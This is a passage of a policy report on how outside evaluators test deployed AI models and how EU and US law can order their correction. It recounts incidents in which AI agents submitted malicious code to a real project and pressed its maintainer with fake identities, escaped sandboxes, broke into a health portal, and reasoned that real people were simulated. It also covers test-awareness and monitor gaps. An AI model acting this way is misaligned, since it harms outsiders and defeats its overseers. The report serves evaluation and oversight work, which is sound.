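A temporary correction can meet a lower standard than a permanent one, but it needs a second deadline for the permanent correction. Some car makers replaced old Takata inflators with new ones of the same design, which were much safer at first because the propellant takes years to degrade. With parts so scarce, this was better than leaving the old inflators in place. But owners who had already had the recall repair had to return for a second, and the last of these second repairs did not have to begin until September 2020.

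## What an outside evaluation can show about a deployed AI model

An outside evaluator can test a deployed model with all the company's instructions, tools and filters in place, which shows what could happen to the public today. The evaluator can also switch off some of these parts and test the rest, for example removing the filters to see what could happen if somebody got past them.

Evaluations of the same model can give very different results depending on the safeguards around it. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, sells one model under two names, as *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and organisations must apply for access. An evaluator might find a failure in Mythos that no Fable user would see, because a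 filter would stop it.

Filters can also add another model's defects to a product. When Fable blocks a cybersecurity request, an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). An evaluator who sends Fable 1,000 such requests may therefore be testing Opus 4.8 part of the time.

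The right configuration to test depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, has found that giving a model more computing power changes how capable it appears. Evaluators who want to know the most a model can do therefore give it generous resources and remove the filters. AISI considers predicting whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance a significantly harder scientific problem than measuring what it can do. A model that can break into a network may never try to, and a test designed to bring out that ability shows little about how often the model would use it.

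Even a good test supports conclusions only about the conditions it covered. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of software that detects eye disease from retinal photographs. Accurate detection does not establish that a particular clinic can rely on the software to decide which patients to refer. The version tested also matters. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, the independent evaluation organisation METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

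### Estimating a failure rate

For a given version and configuration, test results are much easier to generalize to all deployed copies of a model than they were for nuclear valves, because every copy has the same weights. Testing one copy 10,000 times is therefore as informative as testing 10,000 copies once each.

The same copy of a model can pass a test and then fail it, because developers usually set models to generate words partly at random. A small change in the wording of a request can also change the odds of a bad answer. If a request fails one time in 20, a developer who repeats it ten times has a 60% chance of seeing no failure (0.95^10). A few clean repeats therefore don't disprove a reported failure. The evaluator has to estimate the failure rate by counting successful runs as well as failures.

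Suppose an evaluator sees 3 failures in 10,000 runs. The best estimate of the failure rate is 0.03%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.006% to 0.088%, a 14-fold range. If customers make a million similar requests a day, the best estimate is 300 failures a day, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 60 to 880.

Even that range is too narrow if the runs are not independent. The evaluator might have written 100 scenarios and run each one 100 times, with all three failures in the same scenario. The test would then provide a fair amount of information about that scenario, which failed 3% of the time, but would have found only one vulnerable scenario in 100. At 95% confidence, up to 5.4% of scenarios of this kind could be vulnerable. If 5.4% were vulnerable and each of those failed 3% of the time, the overall failure rate would be about 1 in 600, nearly twice the earlier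 upper limit. For the same number of runs, it is usually better to test more scenarios than to repeat each one more often.

Neither calculation helps if the test scenarios differ from what customers do. Evaluators choose scenarios where they expect trouble, so the failure rate is normally higher in a test than in ordinary use. It can be lower if customers do something the evaluator did not think of.

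*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) measured how much a single try can overstate a model's reliability. Its 544 questions are easy for people and build on questions that some model had already answered wrongly. Of the 18 models tested, the five best answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The average fell to 86% when models had to answer correctly every time, across repeated tries and close variants of each question.

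The drop in scores over repeated attempts implies that the models got roughly a tenth of the questions right on some attempts and wrong on others. If each model had failed the same 3% of questions every time, its score would have stayed at 97%. A model this inconsistent can pass a short acceptance test and still fail regularly in service. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, so the drop may be smaller for a product that handles only text.

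The 3/n rule still applies when an evaluation finds no failures, so the strength of the result depends on the number of runs. Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research and found no confirmed cases (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). Sabotage is also hard to recognise, since a competent saboteur would try to make it look like an honest mistake.

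### The July 2026 incident and its re-test

In July 2026 AISI tested whether seven AI models could break into simulated computer networks, running the exercise 122 times. The models worked as agents, acting on their own over many steps. AISI had switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters and left the internet connected, which was common practice. AISI's *Incident Report* describes ten runs in which an agent acted against real people or organisations unconnected to the test. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

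Nine of the ten failures occurred in the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and the tenth was with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5's failure rate was therefore 21%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 36% if the runs were independent. But one agent left public messages and accounts behind, and later agents found and used them. Some of the nine failures may therefore share a cause, which would make them weaker evidence about the rate than nine independent failures.

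The test was also partly at fault. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve within its limits, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Yet an agent also took unsanctioned action in runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. The incident alone could not show how much of the behaviour was due to the model and how much to the set-up.

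AISI published a re-test in October. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, returned to the point in the original run just before the model submitted the malicious code, and proceeded as follows:

1. They condensed the run so far into a summary. Models normally work from such summaries on long tasks, because the full record becomes too long for them to process.
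2. They edited the summary, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access made up the responses of its tools, so nothing it did could reach anyone.
4. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would be within the limits of the task and whether it would harm a real person.

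With about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 edits. Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section to the summary with an explicit instruction not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

That is 12%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 31%. As an interim restriction, the instruction would have prevented most of the attacks, but nobody could rely on it alone. It might work better in the operator's own instructions, where operators normally set a model's limits, than in a summary of earlier work.

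The difference between what a model says and what it does matters to anyone designing a re-test. An evaluator who only asked Mythos 5 about the attack would have concluded that it knew not to attack. Järviniemi and colleagues compared the answers and conduct of seven models, and six frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The finding depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and conduct was clear in just three models.

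Järviniemi and colleagues also looked for a cause. Mythos 5 often justified the attack by writing that the maintainer was simulated, and it gave a larger number of clearly invalid reasons for this than any other model they tested. For example, it treated signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence that the maintainer was an AI. None of the clearly invalid reasons, from any model, pointed towards the maintainer being real, as some should have if the mistakes were random. The researchers call this a form of "motivated reasoning" and think it probably comes from training that favours completing the task, but their evidence is indirect and they had no access to details of the training.

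Anthropic ran its own replays and got a similar result. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. This makes it unlikely that AISI's simulator caused the behaviour.

Neither set of replays shows what would have happened with the normal safeguards on. Anthropic says its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. But Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of a similar incident in its own tests, which found that one of its monitors would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's reasoning made it look acceptable. An evaluator could settle this by repeating the replays with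 the monitors running.

### How newer models compared

Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether the incident was a one-off by building 100 simulated scenarios in which a model had a legitimate target and an opportunity to attack a third party. They counted how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to the third party.

Anthropic has run a different test on several versions of Claude, using more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off. Claude could solve most of the tasks only by escaping the sandbox. Help Net Security reports how often each version used credentials or files from outside it.

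| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Anthropic: used credentials or files outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | No figure |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | No figure |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | No figure | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | No figure | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | No figure |
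| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | No figure |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | No figure |

The fall in the attack rate from 39% for Mythos 5 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 is far too large to be chance. The difference between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 is not meaningful, because it amounts to three or four cases in 1,800 scenarios, and chance could easily produce a gap of ten. A newer version is not necessarily a corrected one, since the rate for OpenAI's models rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

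Mythos 5.1 is the most instructive case. Judging by AISI's test alone, Anthropic appears to have nearly fixed the defect, but on Anthropic's own test the model still crossed the boundary in about a fifth of the scenarios. Both results can be right, because the tests measure different conduct, and attacking a stranger is worse than using a stray password. A regulator who saw only AISI's result would still think the model respects limits much better than it does.

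The reasons behind a low attack rate also matter. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0%, but Opus 5.5's written reasoning mostly cited the harm or the limits of the task, while GPT-5.5's mostly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5's score is less reassuring because the model might attack if the obstacles were smaller or its abilities greater. Opus 4.8 often reached its text limit before finishing, so its 8% may also be too low.

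### Corrections that fit only the test

A developer that learns which test its model failed can train the model on similar cases. Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tried this on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*. Training on cases like those in the test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits. Training the model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better, and cut the model's own misbehaviour to about zero on a test built from fictional dilemmas, although the training cases did not resemble the test. Training on documents about how Claude should act and why, and on stories of AIs behaving well, also helped.

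Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed cars to pass a test, but a model can develop a similar defect without anybody intending it, because training rewards good behaviour only in the situations it covers. A developer could therefore report in good faith that it had corrected a failure when the model had only learned to pass the test.

One remedy is to re-test with scenarios the developer has never seen, which helps, though perhaps not always. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which developers compete on published test scores. Keeping the tests private brought scores closer to customers' actual satisfaction on most tests but moved them further from it on a few. The simulation is stylised and offered as a source of hypotheses, so the result is a reason to check private tests against experience, but not to publish them. Using two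 different kinds of test, as with Mythos 5.1, gives further protection.

Results are harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested. In AISI's 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 suggested in only 2% of runs that its conduct might be under test, while GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% that its tools' responses were fabricated. Newer Claude models suspected a test much more often than Mythos 5 did and attacked much less, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was real. Anthropic acknowledges the same difficulty with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model.

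A suspicious model could also behave worse in a simulation than in reality if it treats the exercise as a game, which is a fair reason not to take GPT-6 Astra's 32% at face value. But Mythos 5 attacked a real person while writing that the person was simulated, so a model's claim that a situation is simulated gives little assurance about what it will do outside a test. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad conduct as important evidence even when the model has noted that it is in a simulation. A clean result deserves much less weight if the model suspected a test.

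Records of past runs can supplement staged tests. After four incidents in which Claude models reached real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The review found the four known incidents and no others as serious. Such a search covers far more runs than any evaluator could stage, but it can miss failures that the reviewing model, in this case also a Claude model, does not recognise.

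### Access, independence and legal protection

AISI could run its re-test only because it had far more access than a customer. It had the record of the original run and the full written reasoning of every model it analysed, and it could switch off the filters. With only the public product, an evaluator could have found some of the failures but could hardly have learned that Mythos 5's reasons were so one-sided, or that GPT-5.5 held back mainly for practical reasons.

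An evaluator with access to a model may still have a conflict of interest if the model's developer pays it or buys other services from it. Dave and colleagues note that the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, proposed minimum conditions in 2025 covering access to models, payment that depends on the result, and when an evaluator should withdraw because of a conflict.

The July incident involved a less obvious conflict of interest. AISI was investigating a failure that its own set-up had helped to cause, and Anthropic was investigating its own product. Each had some reason to emphasise the other's part in the failure, which makes their broad agreement more convincing. Both are also sharing material with METR for a separate review. METR has eight weeks and access to the transcripts for its investigation of Anthropic's four earlier incidents, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential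 information with it.

Developers can also test each other's models. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published results from running their own safety tests on each other's public models. Rivals have the expertise and motive to search hard for faults, but they also have a motive to make each other look bad, and their tools may not suit the other's product. Anthropic admitted its set-up might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, especially in tasks with external tools, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*.

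Researchers who have no agreement with the developer also need legal protection. A company's terms of use may forbid requests that a safety test requires, so a researcher who reports a failure may be admitting to a breach. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls on developers to set up broad programmes for reporting flaws, with a legal safe harbour for researchers who follow the rules. It also proposes a standard form for reports, and a way to pass each report on to everyone it may affect, because a method of getting past one company's filters may work on another's. AISI explored a similar idea with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in September 2025, asking how far the disclosure practices of computer security could work for AI safeguards.

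A developer's safe harbour protects a researcher only against action by that developer. GitHub, which hosts the software project in the July incident, confirmed that some of the agent's actions broke its terms of service. An evaluator whose test harms outsiders may have to answer to them, whatever Anthropic or OpenAI has promised.

An outsider might check more than a model's performance on tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes that auditors use deep, secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security. It defines four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checks designed to remain reliable even if somebody is trying to deceive the auditor. The higher levels would be better at detecting a correction that works only on the test, since an auditor who could see the training data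 could check whether that data resembled the test.

Developers have serious reasons to limit access, including the risk of copying. Anthropic reports that rivals train their own models on Claude's outputs on an industrial scale, which can reproduce its abilities without its safeguards. To make this harder, the company prevents users from editing the earlier part of a conversation to extract Claude's reasoning. AISI's replays also depended on editing the model's context, so such protections could hinder outside researchers.

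Giving outside evaluators access to a model also creates a risk of misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that only vetted people and organisations have direct access to the less restricted version. An evaluator with the filters off has a more dangerous tool than the public does, and AISI's own test showed that even an experienced evaluator can lose control of it. Records of test runs may also contain private or sensitive information.

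These are good reasons to demand strong security from evaluators and to hide a model's reasoning from the public, but they don't justify refusing to show it to a qualified evaluator. AISI and Anthropic found a workable compromise for the July transcripts, in which a few researchers on each side read the full text and a larger group worked from a redacted version. However, AISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements, so a developer that disliked a finding could decline the next test unless a regulator had the power to require it.

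## Legal powers to order the correction of AI systems

An evaluator can report a failure, but a body with legal authority has to make the developer correct it. In the European Union, the AI Act gives this authority to national regulators for AI systems and to the European Commission for the large models that many of those systems use. The United States has no comparable statute. NHTSA could press Tesla to recall Autopilot because Autopilot is part of a car, but it has no such power over a chatbot or a coding agent. The American government has nevertheless forced one company to withdraw its newest models, and several proposed laws would give such orders a firmer legal basis.

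### The European procedure for AI systems

The AI Act treats models and systems separately. A system is the product people use, such as a program that ranks job applicants, and it may run on another company's model. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which are either safety components of regulated products or tools for listed purposes such as hiring, education and law enforcement. The Act sets out these steps:

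1. Under Article 20, a provider (normally the developer) that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the cause and inform the regulator.
2. Under Article 79, a national regulator that has sufficient reason to suspect such a danger in any AI system evaluates it against the whole Act.
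3. If the system breaks the Act, the regulator orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The regulator sets the deadline, which may not exceed 15 working days and must be shorter if other EU product law says so.
4. If the company does not do enough in that time, the regulator provisionally restricts or bans the system in its own country and notifies the Commission and the other member states.
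5. They have three months to object. If nobody does, the measure stands and every member state must restrict the system. If somebody does, Article 81 gives the Commission six months from the notification to decide whether the measure was justified.

The limit of 15 working days is strict, but it runs only from the order. The Act sets no time limit for the evaluation that comes first, and the EU's general rules on product checks normally give a company at least 10 working days to respond before an order. Correction could therefore take five weeks from the regulator's finding. The company must correct every affected system it has supplied anywhere in the EU. If it refuses, it could go on selling in the other 26 countries for another six months while the Commission decides, unless those countries act on their own. For AI practices that the Act prohibits outright, the three-month period is cut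 to 30 days and the six-month period to 60.

Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. For example, software that assesses video interviews might pass every required test and later be found to mark down applicants who stammer. The regulator can order the company to remove the risk by a date it sets, and the Commission reviews the order. This is the part of the Act that best fits a latent defect. Without it, a company could reply that it had met every requirement, much as a British carmaker can point to a vehicle's type approval.

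Most of these provisions are not yet in use. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus came into force six days earlier (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026) and postponed them. These duties, including Article 20, now begin on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and on August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). Regulators can already use Article 79, but until the high-risk duties apply, they can enforce little with it beyond the rules on prohibited practices and some transparency rules. Article 82 covers only high-risk systems, so it has almost nothing to apply to yet.

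Besides the delay, the Act has gaps in how it covers AI agents. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones. Writing software is not obviously on the list of high-risk purposes, even though a faulty coding agent could do a lot of damage. They also argue that the Act relies on a system's risks staying fairly stable after release, which is doubtful for an agent that adapts to its tasks and chooses its own tools.

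Divided enforcement may further delay intervention, as Gardhouse and colleagues warn. If an agent misbehaves, the fault may lie in the model, which the Commission's AI Office supervises, or in the product around it, which a national regulator may supervise. The Omnibus also expands the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Commission originally proposed that the office should supervise any system that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. This makes sense for a product such as ChatGPT, because the same company would have to correct the fault whether it lay in the model or the filters.

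### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, since August 2, 2026. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and its provider has extra duties to assess and reduce that risk.

A case may begin with the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who can alert the AI Office if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level. Under Article 92, the office can then evaluate the model or appoint outside experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, the Commission may request that the provider:

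- comply with its duties under the Act;
- reduce a systemic risk, if the evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about one;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

A provider that ignores such a request, or refuses access for an evaluation, risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The EU's courts can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Before any request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and if the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding.

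These powers come close to those of a vehicle or aviation regulator, but they have no fixed deadline at any stage. Some flexibility is reasonable, because a developer can add a filter in days while retraining a model may take months. The Commission also doesn't have to use its powers. An evaluator such as AISI could send its findings to the panel or the AI Office, and neither would have to do anything with them. A failure that harms a few people at a time might also not count as a risk at Union level.

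The Commission does not appear to have publicly used Article 92 or 93 in the first four months. This is weak evidence of reluctance, because an evaluation takes time and a structured dialogue can be private. Providers of models released before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Well before these powers existed, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI on March 30, 2023, to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It relied on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which lets regulators restrict or ban the processing of personal data. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people what it collected, that it had no apparent legal basis for gathering personal data to train its models, and that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people. OpenAI also had no age check, although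 its terms excluded children under 13.

OpenAI had 20 days to report what it was doing about these problems or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its turnover. It blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day. On April 11 the Garante set out what OpenAI had to do to have the restriction lifted, with most of it due by April 30.

| Deadline in 2023 | Condition |
|---|---|
| On reopening | Ask users in Italy to confirm their age |
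| April 30 | Explain how it uses personal data; base training on consent or legitimate interest, not on a contract with users; let people object to this use and have false information about them corrected or erased |
| May 15 | Begin a publicity campaign in the Italian media |
| May 31 | Submit a plan for a proper age verification system |
| September 30 | Put that system into operation |

OpenAI restored the service on April 28, after four weeks. It had published fuller privacy notices, added a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and started asking new users for their date of birth. It said it could not yet correct false statements the model made about people, so it offered to erase the data instead.

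The order worked quickly partly because the Garante listed its conditions, gave each a date, and let the service reopen before the hardest one, age verification, was due. But the corrections were also easy to check, since anybody could open the website and see whether the notice and the form were there. Almost all the changes were to the product around the model. OpenAI said it could not meet the one demand that concerned the model's own output, which was to correct false statements. An order to make a model stop attacking other people's computers would consist almost entirely of demands of that kind.

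### The American export order of June 2026

The United States has restricted a deployed AI model without a law designed for that purpose. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a more heavily filtered version of a restricted model, Claude Mythos 5. Three days later, the Commerce Department used its powers over exports to order Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those it employed. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Axios reported that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

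The government cited a demonstrated method of bypassing the safeguards but disclosed no specific finding about national security. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a legal process "grounded in technical facts". It then trained a classifier (a filter that recognises a particular kind of request) to block the method, and restored Fable worldwide on July 1.

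That was 13 weekdays after the order, which would have met the EU's limit of 15 working days. A short deadline therefore seems realistic when a new filter is enough. It is much less clear what the filter had to achieve. According to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026), the government lifted this restriction, and a related one on OpenAI's next model, through informal negotiations. A public order set out what Washington's Metro had to prove before its trains returned, but outsiders cannot tell whether anyone tested Anthropic's filter against other ways around the safeguards or only against the one that had caused the problem.

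The order had the advantage of taking effect within hours, when a formal procedure might have left the models available for weeks. But an order can be fast without being secret. The FAA's emergency directives also take effect at once, and each states the defect and what owners must do about it.

AI laws often lack rules for restarting a system after it has been stopped. Perez examined 40 laws and other instruments on AI in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found only seven with a binding requirement to be able to stop a system. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system could resume.

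Legal authority may also be only part of the problem. Perez had two language models from different laboratories classify 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI, and in about 80% of them nobody stopped the system. In the incidents that someone could have stopped, what was missing was mostly legal or institutional for economic and informational harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agents. The method is rough, because published accounts of an incident often don't explain why nobody intervened. Still, the results suggest that a law on AI agents should require developers to maintain a working means of stopping them, since an order is of little use without one.

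### Incidents that companies handled themselves

A regulator can't order a correction for a failure it has not heard about. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). For about three months, Australian officials could not have demanded a re-test, restricted the agent or searched the portal for damage, whatever powers they had.

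Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. Under the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act, providers should make a first report within five days if a model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The European duty might not cover an attack on an Australian computer, but five days is a useful comparison with three months.

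OpenAI also restricted its own work twice in the following months. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. From September 20 to October 1 it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access, that the company's strongest models continually test the containment, and that a central system can cut off a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

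These changes are substantial and show that a company can act quickly when it wants to. But OpenAI itself decided what to pause, for how long, and what had to be in place before it resumed. The pauses also applied to models in development, so they are weak evidence of how readily a company would withdraw a product that customers pay for.

The American government has so far encouraged AI companies to regulate themselves. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A White House body called the SI Force has since given developers until December 31 to hire outside auditors. Senator Adam Schiff has argued that such commitments can't last, because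 a company that puts safety first may fall behind one that does not (MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*). The same reasoning explains why airlines can accept expensive groundings under airworthiness directives, since every competitor with the same airplane has to bear the expense too.

### Four American proposals

As of early December 2026, four proposals, none yet law, would give the Commerce Department power to block dangerous models: three bills that were before Congress or in draft, and a draft law that Anthropic had circulated privately.

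- The FRONTIER Act came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. They introduced it in July, and Trahan published a revised version in November, which Obernolte has not formally joined.
- Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3.
- The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy.
- Politico published Anthropic's draft on October 16, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it.

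The table draws mainly on that summary, on the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July bill, and on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which compares the three congressional proposals.

| Proposal | What triggers intervention | Who evaluates | What the government could stop | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Private organisations with a federal licence | Development, internal use or deployment | July text blocks new state rules on the same subjects; November revision keeps stronger ones |
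| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model, which needs approval first | Independent organisations | Any release without approval | Keeps stronger ones |
| SAFE AI Act | Failure to meet federal standards, or a serious and immediate danger | Government staff inside the companies | Internal or public deployment; emergency halts | Keeps stronger ones |
| Anthropic's draft | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Private evaluators registered with the government | Release or use | Overrides some |

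The MONITOR Act puts the main check before release, as aircraft certification does. That would catch some defects early, but this report concerns failures that approval has missed. The other three proposals expressly cover models already in use.

The thresholds in the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft are very high for a power to correct defects. Under the FRONTIER Act, the harm must come from a single incident. Takata's airbags, which killed people in separate crashes, would never have met such a test. The risk must also involve weapons, serious crimes committed by an AI without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. A model that regularly gave dangerous medical advice would not qualify, however many people it harmed. The attack by Mythos 5 on a software project in July 2026 would probably not have qualified unless the government could show that it might have led to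 harm large enough to meet the threshold.

Such a narrow trigger is reasonable because the FRONTIER Act would let an official suspend a product that millions of people use before any hearing, and that kind of power should be rare. The bill also leaves generally applicable laws in force, so people who receive harmful advice could still sue. But lawsuits come after the harm and usually end in compensation. The bill therefore gives officials a strong power to deal with catastrophes but little power over an ordinary defect that a developer is slow to correct.

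Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after an incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is a deliberate search for failures). Even a serious failure would not count if an outside evaluator found it in a test. The exclusion presumably spares companies from reporting every bad laboratory result. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that agents in an internal test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but it is doubtful whether the bill would have covered that incident.

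### Deadlines and courts

Of the four proposals, the FRONTIER Act has the clearest procedure for a model that turns out to be dangerous after release. It would require developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years to retain a licensed evaluator with continuous access to their unredacted records. If the evaluator decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce.

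The Secretary could then issue a provisional order. The developer would normally first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Each order would have to list the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to the federal courts in Washington, D.C. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

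All these time limits apply to the evaluator and the government. The bill sets no deadline for the developer to correct the model, and accounts of the other three proposals mention none either. A developer whose model is suspended hardly needs a deadline, since it loses money every day. The expiry dates are more worrying because an uncorrected model could return to service if the Commerce Department were short of staff and missed the 90 days, although they also protect a company from an order that officials have forgotten. At Metro, by contrast, a delay only kept the trains out of service for longer.

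The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that, under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The model could stay in use during the case, whereas an NRC order can take effect before any hearing. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

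Anthropic called the proposals sensible policies that it had advocated since June. After the export order, it understandably wants a judge to look at the evidence before the government acts. The FRONTIER Act addresses much of the same concern in a different way, by putting the burden of proof on the Secretary and making its procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If the danger is imminent, it is better to act first and hold the hearing within days.

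Anthropic may have changed its position since then. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that on November 30 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation. It includes independent testing, government authority to block unsafe models, and evaluators inside companies with access similar to an employee's. Critics in Congress considered the outline inadequate. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

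The SAFE AI Act would probably give the government the most power. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues regard this delay as the draft's biggest problem. Until those measures start, the government could halt a model but would have no binding standards for deciding whether a corrected one was good enough to return to use.

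### Who should do the testing

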